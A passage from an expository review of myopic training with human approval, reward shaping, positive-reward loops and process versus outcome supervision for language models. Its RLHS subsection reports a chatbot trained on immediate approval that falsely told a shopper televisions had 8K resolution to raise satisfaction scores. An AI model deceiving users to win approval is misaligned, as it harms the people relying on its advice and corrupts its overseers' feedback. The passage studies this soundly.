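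The following rewards produce those totals:

| Path | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | One-step total | Two-step total | Full return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper | +1 | −10 | +100 | +1 | −9 | +91 |
| Lower | −1 | +10 | −100 | −1 | +9 | −91 |

The agent with a one-step horizon chooses correctly by luck, because the upper path happens to be better both at first and over the whole task. With a two-step horizon, the agent counts the dip on the upper path but not the recovery, so it chooses the wrong path. A three-step horizon covers the whole task, so the agent chooses correctly again. Optimising over the full episode always earns the highest reward, but performance need not improve steadily as the horizon grows.

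Accurate approval removes the problem at every horizon. If the overseer adds the value of the state at the end of the two-step window, the upper path scores −9 + 100 = 91 and the lower path scores 9 − 100 = −91. Farquhar and colleagues' objective for longer horizons includes a similar approval term just beyond the window.

*Truncated Horizon Policy Search* (Sun, Bagnell and Boots, 2018) studies how far ahead a learner must plan when an "oracle", much like the overseer, gives it estimates of future cost. The learner needs to plan only one step ahead if the oracle is perfect, but further if the oracle is poor. The paper's method therefore optimises over a limited number of steps, and in experiments it beat both ordinary reinforcement learning and imitation, even with an imperfect oracle. A longer horizon can thus make up for poor foresight, although the two-path example shows that adding one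 more step does not always help.

### Approval as reward shaping

Farquhar and colleagues describe approval as a kind of *reward shaping*, which means adding extra rewards to guide a learner. Careless shaping can change which behaviour is best. Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), give the example of a cyclist who gets a reward of −1 for each move and 100 for reaching the goal. Adding a bonus of 3 for each move in the right direction makes forward moves worth +2, while backward moves are still worth −1. Each round trip forward and back then earns 1, so the cyclist can do better by riding in circles forever. Two researchers ran into the same problem when they rewarded a simulated bicycle for heading towards a goal but did not punish it for heading away. It rode around the starting point in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

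Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this. The designer assigns each state a *potential* $\Phi(s)$, a number for how promising it is, and adds the change in potential to the reward for each move:

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

If each place is worth 3 more than the one before it, a forward move gains 3 and a backward move loses 3, so a round trip gains nothing from the shaping. If the potential is zero at the end of an episode, every potential except the first cancels over the whole episode. The shaping then adds up to $-\Phi(s_0)$, which no action can change because it depends only on the starting state. The best policy therefore stays the same.

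Now let the potential be the optimal value function itself. The shaped reward for a single step is

$$r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V^*(s')] - V^*(s) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$$

The last term is the same for every action in a state, so it doesn't affect the agent's choice. Without it, the shaped reward is the reward plus Farquhar and colleagues' ideal approval. Klassen notes that with this potential the optimal value of every state becomes zero, which would make learning easy. The shaped reward already accounts for the whole future, so the agent doesn't need to look beyond the next step. The shaped reward also equals the advantage under the best policy, which connects this theorem to COACH, where the ideal feedback is the advantage under the agent's current policy.

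A bad potential can change what a myopic agent does even when it doesn't change what an ordinary agent does. Suppose the overseer in the cash example gives the start a potential of 0 and the invested state a potential of 1, when the invested state is really worth 5. An ordinary agent that invests receives −1 + 1 = 0 and then 5 − 1 = 4. The total is 4, the same as without the potentials, and more than the 2 from taking the cash, so it still invests. A myopic agent compares only the first reward of 0 with 2, so it takes the cash. Its training ignores the second step, where the overseer's mistake would have cancelled out.

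*On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) shows that this problem affects any finite horizon $H$, which includes myopic training, where $H = 1$. Shaping then changes the total by $\gamma^H \Phi(s_H) - \Phi(s_0)$. Since the agent's actions affect $s_H$, the last potential can change which policy is best.

Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several common algorithms, potential-based shaping leads to the same learning updates as initializing the action values from the potential. If the overseer's evaluations supply the potential, such a learner starts with them as a first guess that it can correct from experience. A myopic agent never makes that correction, so it depends on the overseer being right.

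### When a crude forecast is good enough

The theory so far requires good comparisons between actions, but not good predictions of how much each will earn. Even crude predictions can be enough. In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) studied 155 tasks from standard benchmarks, including simplified Atari games and small grid worlds. They computed how much an agent would earn after each action if it moved at random from then on. In about two-thirds of the tasks, always taking the action with the highest computed earnings was optimal.

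By the policy improvement theorem, such an agent can't do worse than random play. Surprisingly, it often does as well as possible. Estimates based on random play are far below what a competent player could earn, but the best action often still has the highest estimate. PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, found the best policy in 80 of the 104 tasks with this property and in only 15 of the other 51.

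Laidlaw and colleagues turned this into a measure of difficulty. Their planning algorithm tries every sequence of $k$ actions, follows each with $m$ random continuations, and takes the first action of the sequence with the best average. With $A$ actions available and $T$ steps in the task, it needs $T^2 A^k m$ steps of experience in total. This equals $T^2 A^H$, where

$$H = k + \log_A m$$

A task's *effective horizon* is the smallest $H$ that gives the algorithm at least an even chance of finding the best policy. For example, with four actions, one step of lookahead and 16 random continuations per action, $H$ is $1 + \log_4 16 = 3$. Laidlaw and colleagues calculate an effective horizon of at most 10.2 for the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway.

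Later rewards still matter when the effective horizon is only a few steps, because the random continuations run to the end of the task and count every reward along the way. If a designer moves all the rewards to the final step, the effective horizon can stay short, but a myopic agent without approval receives no useful signal until then. The result suggests that an overseer might be able to supply the missing foresight with only a rough idea of how each action would turn out.

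The benchmark tasks were deterministic. In *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023) added a 25% chance at each step that the game would repeat the agent's previous action. Choosing each action by its value under random play still achieved at least 95% of the best possible return in more than half the tasks.

In some tasks the property is certain to hold. *Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) considers mathematics problems in which a language model writes one token at a time and receives a reward only if the final answer is correct. Each token starts a separate branch of possible solutions, and the random-play value of a token is proportional to the chance of finishing correctly if every later token is chosen at random. This chance is above zero exactly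 when a correct solution is still reachable. An agent that always takes the token with the highest value will therefore reach a correct solution if one is reachable at the start. A perfect overseer for such a task would only need to tell dead ends from positions that can still lead to a solution.

However, measuring these values can be impractical. For example, a lock might open for only one ten-digit combination. Guessing the remaining digits at random opens it one time in a billion if the first digit is correct, and never if it is wrong. The correct first digit therefore has the highest value under random play, but finding it this way would take billions of trials. Laidlaw and colleagues show that in tasks like this the effective horizon is roughly as long as the task itself.

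The same choice is easy for someone who knows the combination, because the right first digit leads to success and any other leads to failure. The right and wrong digits differ in value by 1 if a competent person continues, and by a billionth if a random guesser does. So how accurately an overseer must evaluate each action depends on who they imagine will finish the task.

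## Which tasks can people judge action by action?

People can judge single actions well when they can see the whole situation and already know a good next move, such as when they steer a robot through a small maze. In such tasks, a myopic agent can succeed with human scores that would make a far-sighted agent fail. People judge less well when whether an action is good depends on facts they can't check, especially if the agent is their only source for those facts.

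### The positive-reward loop

Suppose a robot has to walk down a corridor to a door five steps away, and the task ends when it gets there. The trainer gives +1 for each step forward and −0.5 for each step back. Walking straight to the door earns 5. Pacing one step forward and one step back earns 0.5 per round trip, so eleven round trips earn 5.5, which is already more than walking to the door, and the robot can keep pacing forever. A robot that maximises the undiscounted sum of its rewards will therefore never reach the door. A myopic robot compares +1 with −0.5 at every step and walks straight there.

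Discounting helps only if it is fairly heavy. When the robot is one step from the door, going through earns 1. Stepping back and then forward again, over and over, earns

$$(-0.5 + \gamma)(1 + \gamma^2 + \gamma^4 + \dots) = \frac{\gamma - 0.5}{1-\gamma^2}$$

which is more than 1 when $\gamma$ is above about 0.82. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the robot walks up to the door and paces in front of it.

Knox and Stone, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, call this the "positive circuits" problem. The simulated bicycle went round in circles for the same reason, but here the rewards come from a person who probably means each one as a comment on the latest step. The trainer could remove the loop by punishing backward steps at least as heavily as they reward forward ones. In a larger task they would have to do this for every possible loop, which Knox and Stone think would feel very unnatural.

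People also tend to reward more than they punish. Knox and Stone looked back at 46 people who had trained TAMER agents, 27 on Tetris and 19 on Mountain Car. All but one gave more reward than punishment in total, and the exception gave equal amounts. Even the eight Tetris trainers whose agents couldn't clear ten lines in a game gave more reward than punishment.

### Discounting human reward

Before these studies, researchers who trained agents with human reward had mostly used lower discount factors than are usual in reinforcement learning, without commenting on it. Knox and Stone found values of 0.7, 0.75 and 0.9 in earlier projects, and learned some of these values only by emailing the researchers. One project used 0.99, but its agent acted every 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second away counted about 13% as much as an immediate one.

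Knox and Stone tested whether heavy discounting was necessary by training new agents on each of the 19 models of human reward from the Mountain Car study. They tried 15 discount factors from 0 to 1, gave each agent 4,000 episodes to learn, and ended an episode after 400 steps if the car had not reached the top. With $\gamma = 1$, all 19 models led to the worst possible result, and with $\gamma = 0.99$, 18 of them did. Yet under every model, agents collected more reward per episode at $\gamma = 1$ than at $\gamma = 0$. Knox and Stone watched five of the $\gamma = 1$ agents, and each was looping through the same states.

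That test was unfair to far-sighted agents because the 19 people had been training myopic agents and had probably adapted their feedback to them. In a second experiment, people on Mechanical Turk therefore trained agents live. Each agent had a discount factor of 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1. The task was a maze of 30 squares in which the shortest route to the goal took 19 moves. Trainers first steered the agent themselves, which gave them a chance to learn the route. Training stopped when the agent had reached the goal five times or taken 300 steps.

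The agent knew the layout of the maze and updated its plan for every square about 40 times per move, so it nearly always did what would earn the most reward according to its current model of the trainer. Its failures came from the objective rather than from poor planning.

Success fell steadily as the discount factor rose. Agents with $\gamma = 0$ reached the goal all five times significantly more often than those with $\gamma = 1$ (p = 0.0006) or $\gamma = 0.9$ (p = 0.03), but not significantly more often than those with $\gamma = 0.7$. At every discount factor, the agents that never reached the goal received a higher ratio of reward to punishment than all the agents that did. Of the 42 trainers, 35 created at least one loop with a positive total, including half of those who mostly punished.

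Some trainers noticed the problem and tried to adapt. At discount factors of 0.99 and 1, most gave more punishment than reward, and one trainer in the 0.9 group reported that only the punishment key seemed to work. The extra punishment did not close the gap. The groups were small, with 7 to 10 trainers each, but the result agrees with the Mountain Car test and the corridor calculation.

### When reaching the goal does not end the task

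The robot gets more reward by looping because it gets none after reaching the door. If it instead reappeared at the start each time it went through the door, and could keep earning reward, then walking to the door repeatedly would earn 1 per step, while pacing would earn an average of 0.25. Even a far-sighted robot would then go through the door. Reinforcement learning researchers call this kind of task *continuing*, as opposed to *episodic*. Adding the same positive amount to every reward doesn't change which policy is best in a continuing task, because the agent collects the extra amount whatever it does, but in an episodic task it gives the agent a reason to delay finishing.

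Knox and Stone repeated the maze experiment with this one change and 107 trainers. The disadvantage of far-sighted agents disappeared. Agents with $\gamma = 0.99$ had the highest rate of full success, though not significantly different from that of the myopic agents. Only agents with $\gamma = 1$ did noticeably worse, as expected given that undiscounted sums in an endless task grow without limit.

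Two further tests suggest that the far-sighted agents with $\gamma = 0.99$ had also learned where the goal was, unlike the myopic ones. In the first, Knox and Stone blocked the best route for the agents that had reached the goal five times. With $\gamma = 0.99$, 9 of 19 agents found another way to the goal. One of 14 did so with $\gamma = 0.9$, one of 12 with $\gamma = 1$, and none with values below 0.9. In the second, they started the agents from each of ten squares off the usual route. With $\gamma = 0.99$, 18 of the 19 agents reached the goal from all ten, though some may have visited those squares during training. The trainer of a myopic agent has to teach each detour separately.

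The success of far-sighted agents depended on the small size of the maze. In a large task, an agent can't update its plan for every state and has to concentrate on states near its own. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, tested a planner that explores 40-step routes from the agent's current square. In the continuing maze with $\gamma = 0.99$, agents using this planner first reached the goal after a median of 250 steps, compared with 70 for the original planner. Knox and Stone suspect that positive reward is again responsible, because squares near the agent gain value from the trainer's praise while distant squares keep their initial value of zero, so the agent stays near the squares that have already gained value.

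Results were similar in a continuing version of Mountain Car. The best discount factor was 0.7, but its advantage over full myopia was only 8.4 steps per episode and not statistically significant. Performance fell at every higher value.

Trainers in the episodic maze can solve this problem by punishing every step, so that the agent hurries to the goal to escape. To rule this out, Knox and Stone added a pit closer to the start than the goal was. In the episodic version the pit also ended the task, so constant punishment would drive the agent into it. With the original planner and $\gamma = 0.99$, agents again did much better in the continuing version. In the episodic version, agents with the weaker planner did better than those with the stronger one, perhaps because they were less likely to find a loop with net positive reward.

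In 2014, Knox and Stone recommended myopic learning for applications at the time and far-sighted learning in continuing tasks as a direction for research. Their recommendation concerns agents that learn while people press reward keys. It does not show that summing human judgements must fail, because the loop does not arise when a task has no end point or when the trainer scores only arrival at the goal.

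### Do people use reward to reinforce or to communicate?

The loops could be mistakes, or trainers may not intend their rewards as something for the agent to maximise. Ho, Cushman and colleagues tested these two possibilities in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*. A dog owner might give a biscuit for each step towards the house. If the owner expects the dog to get as many biscuits as it can, the owner should avoid loops, because a clever dog would walk back and forth to collect more. But if the owner means each biscuit as a sign that the step was correct, a loop does no harm.

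Participants had to teach virtual dogs to reach a house by following a path around a garden, on a grid of nine tiles. In the first experiment, each of 24 dogs made a single move, and the participant responded on a scale that ran from an electric shock through scolding, nothing and praise to a few treats. The researchers also asked which combinations of feedback a dog would welcome. For example, 25 of the 39 participants thought a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by two praises to no feedback at all. The researchers used these answers to look for loops, routes that bring a dog back to its starting tile, whose combined feedback the dog would enjoy by the participant's own account. They found at least one in the feedback of 36 participants.

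The labels on the scale made little difference to how many people gave feedback containing loops. In a follow-up with 80 people, half used only physical rewards and punishments, from a shock to a biscuit, and half used only spoken ones, from a harsh scolding to strong praise. Loops appeared in the feedback of 36 of the 40 people in the physical group and 35 of the 40 in the spoken group.

To test whether people would stop giving loops a positive total once they saw the dog improve, Ho and colleagues scripted a single dog to get better over several days and then walk a six-step loop through the garden and back to the start. After two perfect days, participants still gave the loop a positive total, 0.67 on average, on a scale where one response could be worth at most 1. After seven perfect days, the average total was 0.19, which was not reliably different from zero, but participants were still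 rewarding the correct steps along the path. As in the COACH researchers' dog study, people adjusted their scores as the learner improved, but the scores did not fall all the way to the advantage, which would have been zero by then.

In further experiments, participants trained some learning algorithms that maximised reward and others that treated it as communication. Ho and colleagues conclude from all the experiments that people are strongly biased towards using reward to communicate. This favours myopic agents, because an agent that takes the action with the highest predicted score treats the score as a judgement of that action.

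But only some participants judged the actions themselves. When the researchers grouped them by their pattern of feedback, 15 rewarded correct moves and punished incorrect ones. Another 16 mostly responded to where the dog ended up, so they rewarded a step onto the path even if the dog was walking away from the house. These scores could give a myopic agent on the path little reason to prefer moving forward to moving back, even in a task that takes only four moves. Ho and colleagues suggest that these people may have wanted to teach the dog to stay on the path before teaching it the whole route.

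### Preferences that track advantage

In reward modelling, people compare short clips of behaviour, and agents are trained to maximise the sum of scores learned from those comparisons. This often works well. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) offer a possible explanation for why these agents usually don't get stuck in a loop.

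The standard method assumes that people prefer the clip with the higher total reward. Suppose each step in the corridor gives a reward of −1 until the robot reaches the door. One clip shows two steps towards the door and another shows two steps away from it. Both have a total reward of −2, so under this assumption people would choose between them at random. But most people would surely prefer the first. The second puts the robot four steps behind, because the robot has wasted two steps and needs two more to undo them.

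Knox and colleagues call this loss *regret*. For a clip $\sigma$ it is

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = -\sum_t A^*(s_t, a_t)$$

where $A^*$ is the advantage under the best policy. It is zero for a best action and negative for any other. In the corridor, a step forward has an $A^*$ of 0 and a step back has −2. The regret model gives the probability of preferring the first clip as a logistic function of the difference in regret, here $1/(1+e^{-4})$, or about 98%.

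If people compare regret but the algorithm assumes that they compare reward, the algorithm learns an estimate of $A^*$ and then sums it as if it were reward. With a perfect estimate, no action has a positive $A^*$, so no loop can have a positive total, and the policy with the highest sum is still optimal. But the summing is unnecessary, because an agent that takes the action with the highest $A^*$ is already optimal.

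If the estimate is imperfect, summing the scores can make the agent loop again. The two clips in a comparison normally have the same length, so adding 1.5 to the score of every step raises both totals equally and fits the preferences just as well. In the corridor, a step forward would then score 1.5 and a step back −0.5. Each round trip would total 1, so an agent that summed its scores without discounting would pace back and forth forever. A myopic agent would still walk to the door, because a constant error doesn't change which action ranks first. Knox and colleagues find that the harm from summing depends on the highest total score of any loop, and they recommend acting directly on the learned advantage.

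The argument also applies to chatbots. Developers commonly train a chatbot to maximise the score of its next reply alone, which amounts to setting $\gamma$ to zero between turns. This would be hard to justify if the scores were rewards, because a reply affects the rest of the conversation. But if the scores are optimal advantages, they already include those later effects, so the short horizon is correct.

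All this depends on whether people compare regret. Knox and colleagues generated the preferences in their experiments from the regret model, so the results show only what would follow if the model were true. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) provides the evidence about people. It reports that the regret model described human preferences better than the total-reward model and led to better learned behaviour. That work did not use deep learning, and it did not establish how well people estimate regret in a complicated task, which requires knowing what the best continuation would have earned.

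### When the evaluator's forecast misleads

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied what happens when the agent's own words make people's forecasts wrong. In the main experiment, a chatbot advises a shopper on three products, and only the chatbot can see a table of their features. The shopper has a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and chooses a product or leaves without one.

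The researchers scored each outcome by its true usefulness to the shopper. Leaving without a product scores 0, and buying one that fails the requirement scores −1. Buying one that meets the requirement scores the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $500 when the cheapest suitable product costs $400 scores 0.8.

They then trained chatbots on two kinds of feedback. In the first, the evaluator compared conversations immediately. In the second, called *hindsight simulation*, a language model first simulated what happened next (for example, the new television lacked 8K resolution), and then the evaluator gave feedback. Under immediate feedback, satisfaction ratings rose throughout training while true usefulness fell below zero. In one example, the chatbot claimed that two of the televisions had 8K resolution when none did. Under hindsight simulation, satisfaction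 and usefulness rose together, and the chatbot told the shopper that no option met the requirement.

The difference lies in whose beliefs determine the score. In simplified notation, let $U(s)$ be the usefulness of an outcome when the true state of the world is $s$. Immediate feedback estimates

$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim b}\,[U(s)]$$

where $b$ stands for the shopper's beliefs after the conversation. The chatbot can raise this figure either by helping or by changing $b$. Hindsight simulation replaces $b$ with the beliefs of a separate simulator that has not seen the conversation. The simulator may be wrong, but the chatbot can't profit by misleading it.

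Suppose a television has a 10% chance of meeting the requirement, no suitable set is cheaper, and the chatbot's praise leads the shopper to think the chance is 90%. The shopper expects a usefulness of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, but the true expected usefulness is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8. Honest advice would lead the shopper to buy nothing, which has a usefulness of 0. The evaluator overrates the praise by 1.6, which is more than the real difference of 0.8 between the two replies, so the condition for easy credit assignment fails. Such an error is worse than random error of the same size, because training strengthens whichever replies the evaluator overrates most.

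In the main experiment, a language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played both the shopper and the evaluator in place of human judges, and the chatbots were small models from 2023 and 2024. Liang and colleagues also ran an online study with people and report that hindsight training improved both participants' satisfaction and the true usefulness of the advice. The main experiment is good evidence that training on immediate approval can teach an agent to deceive when the evaluator depends on it for information, but it doesn't show how often people would be misled in this way in other tasks.

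Hindsight feedback can still train a myopic agent if each conversation receives one score and the agent ignores the scores of later conversations. But the evaluator then no longer has to predict the consequences, because they have already happened or been simulated.

### Features of tasks that people can judge

Across these experiments, feedback on single actions worked best where four things were true:

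1. The evaluator could see progress. Maze trainers saw the agent and the goal on the same screen, whereas the shoppers had to rely on the chatbot's description.
2. Mistakes were easy to reverse. A wrong turn in the maze usually costs two moves, one to make it and one to undo it, so a trainer's occasional error does little damage.
3. There were few actions to compare. The maze has 30 squares and four moves, or 120 combinations, and the trainer only has to teach those near the route.
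4. The evaluator knew a good next move. This can make up for a lack of visible progress. In Mountain Car, trainers who had practised driving knew when to back away from the goal.

No experiment varied these features one at a time, so their relative importance is uncertain. The evidence that reversibility matters is particularly indirect and rests mainly on the theoretical bound, in which the total loss is the sum of the losses from each wrong choice. Knox and Stone's experiment with a pit could have tested this, but it used only far-sighted agents.

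### A robot, an email and a move in Go

Steering a household robot to its charging dock has all four features. The person can see the robot and the dock, knows the way, and has only a few movements to judge. If the robot turns into the kitchen by mistake, it can turn around. The maze results suggest that a myopic robot could learn such a route quickly, but that a suitcase left in the hallway might stop it until someone taught it a detour. Near a staircase, the robot needs a barrier or some other protection, because the trainer's disapproval comes after the step, too late to prevent the first fall.

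A business email is harder to judge. Suppose an agent answers emails for a furniture shop, and a customer asks whether a table will arrive by Friday. One draft promises delivery on Thursday, and another says the shop can't guarantee it before Monday. An evaluator who knows what a good email looks like but hasn't seen the delivery schedule will probably prefer the first, which may be the wrong choice. If the table is late, the customer may cancel, and the shop can't unsend the email.

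A low score that arrives later, with the customer's angry reply, would not discourage a myopic agent from making the promise, as with the bleach in the low cupboard. The shop could instead show the evaluator the schedule, or wait to score the email until the customer has replied. But waiting is slow, and a customer may cancel for reasons unrelated to the email. Single-action feedback therefore suits a message confirming receipt of an order much better than a negotiation, where the value of a concession depends on what the other side does next.

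AlphaGo's Move 37 meets almost none of the conditions that make an action easy for people to judge. More than 300 points on the board were still empty, and a player can't take back a stone. The evaluator could see every stone but couldn't tell who was winning. Most importantly, strong players at first thought the move was a mistake.

A myopic agent trained on strong players' approval might still play Go well. These players can judge most ordinary moves, and if they could accurately estimate their own chances of winning after each one, the policy improvement theorem implies that the agent would play at least as well as they do. Commentators could give AlphaGo's Move 37 a better score if they waited until the end of the game, but they would then have to separate its contribution from that of more than a hundred later moves. A program that estimates the chance of winning from each position could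 score the move immediately, and a myopic agent could learn it from those scores.

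## Does judging each step work for language models?

Judging each step works well for language models on school mathematics, where a person can check one line of working at a time. It works less well for agents that use tools over many turns, because it is often unclear whether a single turn was good. But most studies of step-by-step feedback don't test myopic training, since they add up the step scores or use them only to choose between finished solutions.

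### One reply counts as one action

Developers commonly train chatbots by *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which usually means reward modelling in which people compare single replies instead of clips. In *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, Lang, Calandriello and colleagues (2024) treat this as a decision problem with a horizon of one. The conversation so far is the state, the whole reply is the action, and the episode ends with the reply. They call this "myopic reward maximization".

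Suppose a furniture shop's chatbot sends three replies to a customer who wants a table by Friday. If it promises Friday delivery, its replies score 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1, with the last two low because it has to take back the promise. If it admits that it isn't sure, they score 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9. Single-turn training favours the promise, because 0.9 is higher than 0.6. Training on the sum favours the honest reply, because 2.3 is higher than 1.2. A rater who foresaw the customer's disappointment could also fix the problem by giving the promise a low score.

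The same training is far-sighted within a single reply. A reply of 200 tokens gets one score at the end, which affects the probability of all 200, so training can reinforce the first sentence for making the last one possible. The horizon is one step if a reply counts as an action and 200 steps if a token does. Farquhar and colleagues write that designers using myopic training need to shrink each step to the largest unit they can evaluate accurately.

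### What single-turn training misses

Lang and colleagues argue that people often can't judge a reply until they have seen how the conversation continues. Answering a question directly is usually right, but a chatbot that lacks information may do better to ask the user for details. A rater who sees only the chatbot's question doesn't know how the user will respond or how much that response will improve the chatbot's next answer.

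The researchers tested this with simulated lessons. One language model played a teacher and another played a student with a favourite way of learning, such as class discussion, which the teacher did not know in advance. A larger model, Gemini Ultra, supplied the preferences. The experiment compared training on whole lessons with two kinds of single-turn training:

- In the first, the judge compared two possible replies by their effect on the overall lesson.
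- In the second, the researchers continued the lesson from each reply to the end, and the judge compared the finished lessons.

Both kinds give feedback on one reply while taking the rest of the lesson into account, so both resemble myopic training with far-sighted approval.

Training on whole lessons did better. Gemini Ultra preferred the lessons from multi-turn RLHF to those from the first kind of single-turn RLHF 82% of the time when the teacher had 3 billion parameters, but only 55% of the time when it had 770 million. A method that learned directly from comparisons of whole lessons, without a reward model, won 95% of the time with the larger teacher and 72% with the smaller one.

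Lang and colleagues suggest that the scores are inaccurate because the effect of one reply on a whole lesson is hard to predict. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The second kind of single-turn training replaced the judge's forecast with an actual continuation, yet a smaller model comparing the results rated the second kind better than the first only 48.5% of the time.

They also suggest that the estimates go out of date. A continuation shows what the teacher would do before training, so it becomes a worse guide as the teacher changes. The overseer in the investment example had the same problem and solved it by reassessing the agent's prospects after each round. A fairer test of myopic training would therefore collect new comparisons as the teacher improved. The experiment also used small models and AI judges. Because it changed the feedback and the horizon together, it doesn't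 show how much of the loss came from the short horizon.

### Checking lines of working

Mathematical solutions are better suited to step-by-step judgement, because a reader can often see that a line is wrong before reaching the answer. *Outcome supervision* scores only the final result, while *process supervision* scores each step. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues compared the two on GSM8K, a collection of school word problems with whole-number answers. They used a 70-billion-parameter language model, with 7,118 problems for training and 1,319 for testing.

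For process supervision, annotators saw a problem, a correct solution and the model's solution, and marked the first major mistake. A step counted as a major mistake if it was false, or if the model could no longer reach the right answer without undoing it. The researchers labelled every step before that point correct and the rest incorrect. After removing unreliable annotations and ambiguous problems, they had 9,856 step labels from 1,560 solutions. The second criterion required annotators to look ahead, but only to judge whether the model could still succeed without undoing the step, which is much easier than judging the exact chance of success.

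Outcome supervision needed no annotators. The researchers labelled every step of a solution correct if the final answer was right and incorrect if it was wrong. A reward model trained on these labels estimates, at each step, the chance of reaching the right answer, which makes it a value function for the model that wrote the solutions.

A model can also get the right answer by bad reasoning. In one problem, a man uses six face masks a day and the question is how many he uses in two days. The model wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied six by two and correctly answered 12. Uesato and colleagues therefore measured both how often the final answer was wrong and how often a solution with the right answer contained at least one wrong step. They call the second measure *trace error*.

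| Training | How the solution was chosen from 96 attempts | Trace error | Final-answer error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | Majority vote | 19.8% | 23.5% |
| Imitating human solutions | Majority vote | 11.4% | 22.3% |
| Imitating human solutions | Reward model trained on outcomes | 4.4% | 14.8% |
| Imitating human solutions | Reward model trained on steps | 3.5% | 14.1% |

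Training on final answers produced almost as many right answers as imitating human solutions, but far more of those answers came from faulty reasoning. Choosing solutions with a reward model reduced both wrong answers and faulty reasoning, and it mattered little whether that model was trained on outcomes or steps. The outcome-trained model's predictions matched the human step labels more often than its own training labels, 85% against 77%. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step is easier than working out the answer. They warn that this may not hold in domains outside mathematics where bad behaviour can help an agent get a high score.

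Lightman and colleagues (2023) found a clearer advantage for process supervision on MATH, a harder problem set. They collected 800,000 human step labels, about eighty times as many as Uesato and colleagues, and their process-supervised model solved 78% of a representative sample of the test problems. The harder problems and the extra labels may explain why process supervision helped more. *PRO-Step* (2026) credits Lightman and colleagues with first showing that a reward model that verifies separate steps improves mathematical reasoning. These results provide evidence about the quality of step scores, but little about training with a short horizon.

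### Summed step scores are not myopic

A training algorithm can use the same step scores in two ways. Let $p_t$ be the score for step $t$ of a solution with $T$ steps. Leaving out discounting and baselines, the feedback that reinforces step $k$ is

$$\text{ordinary:}\quad p_k + p_{k+1} + \dots + p_T \qquad\qquad \text{myopic:}\quad p_k$$

If the algorithm adds up the scores, a step gets credit for every later step it makes possible. This training is process supervision, because someone scores each step, but it is not myopic.

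Suppose a problem needs four steps and each correct step scores 1. Restating the question is also correct, so it scores 1 too. A model that restates the question eight times before solving the problem earns 12, whereas one that solves it straight away earns 4. Summed scores therefore reward padding, for the same reason that the robot in the corridor paced back and forth. A myopic model has no incentive to pad or to avoid padding, because a restatement and a useful step both score 1. It will prefer the useful step only if the score reflects progress as well as correctness.

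Learned scores can also hide a long horizon. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) describes AgentPRM, a method that scores the turns of an agent with a critic. The critic learns by *temporal-difference learning*, which moves its estimate of each state's value part of the way towards the immediate reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state:

$$V_{\text{new}}(s) = (1-\alpha)\,V_{\text{old}}(s) + \alpha\,\big(r + \gamma\,V_{\text{old}}(s')\big)$$

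If the current state has an estimated value of 0.2, the next state has 0.8, and there is no immediate reward, then with $\gamma = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.5$ the first estimate rises to 0.5. Through repeated updates, a reward at the end of a task affects the estimates all the way back to the first turn. The agent receives a score for every turn, but its training still depends on later rewards.

One of Uesato and colleagues' methods is myopic because it treats each step as a separate episode. The model writes 96 candidates for the next line, the step-trained reward model picks the best, and the process repeats until the model gives an answer or has written 15 lines. The model then learns to imitate the chosen lines. A second method generates 96 complete solutions and trains the model on the one that the outcome-trained reward model scores highest. Both methods start from the model that had imitated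 human solutions.

The two methods had nearly the same results when a reward model chose among 96 attempts. The one-step method had a final-answer error of 12.9% and a trace error of 3.8%, compared with 12.7% and 3.4% for the whole-solution method. Annotators disagreed enough to make the difference in trace error meaningless. The gap was larger when the model wrote a single solution by always taking the most probable token. Its error fell from 41.1% before this training to 34.4% with the one-step method and 31.2% with the whole-solution method, so the one-step method achieved about two-thirds of the whole-solution method's improvement.

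This is fairly good evidence that myopic training can work on short problems with checkable steps. It doesn't show how much the short horizon alone hurts performance, because the two methods also used different reward models. A cleaner test would keep the step scores the same and change only the horizon, as Farquhar and colleagues did in their experiments on agents that exploit their rewards.

Uesato and colleagues recommend outcome feedback where a reliable and complete measure of success exists, and process feedback elsewhere. For example, one can evaluate a computer chip by measuring its area and power consumption, whereas judging each design decision takes detailed expertise. They think process-based methods can compete with outcome-based ones in general only if people's understanding improves, perhaps with help from iterated amplification.

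### Why reasoning models returned to final answers

Developers soon had a reason to prefer judging outcomes in mathematics and programming, because a computer can easily check the result. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) notes that Lightman and colleagues had hired experts to label steps by hand, which is difficult to scale. The Chinese company DeepSeek favoured automatic checks of answers in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) because it considered them resistant to manipulation.

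In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company described training a model called R1-Zero with rewards only for a correct answer and the required format. For each question, the model wrote 16 solutions. The algorithm compared each solution's reward $r_i$ with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

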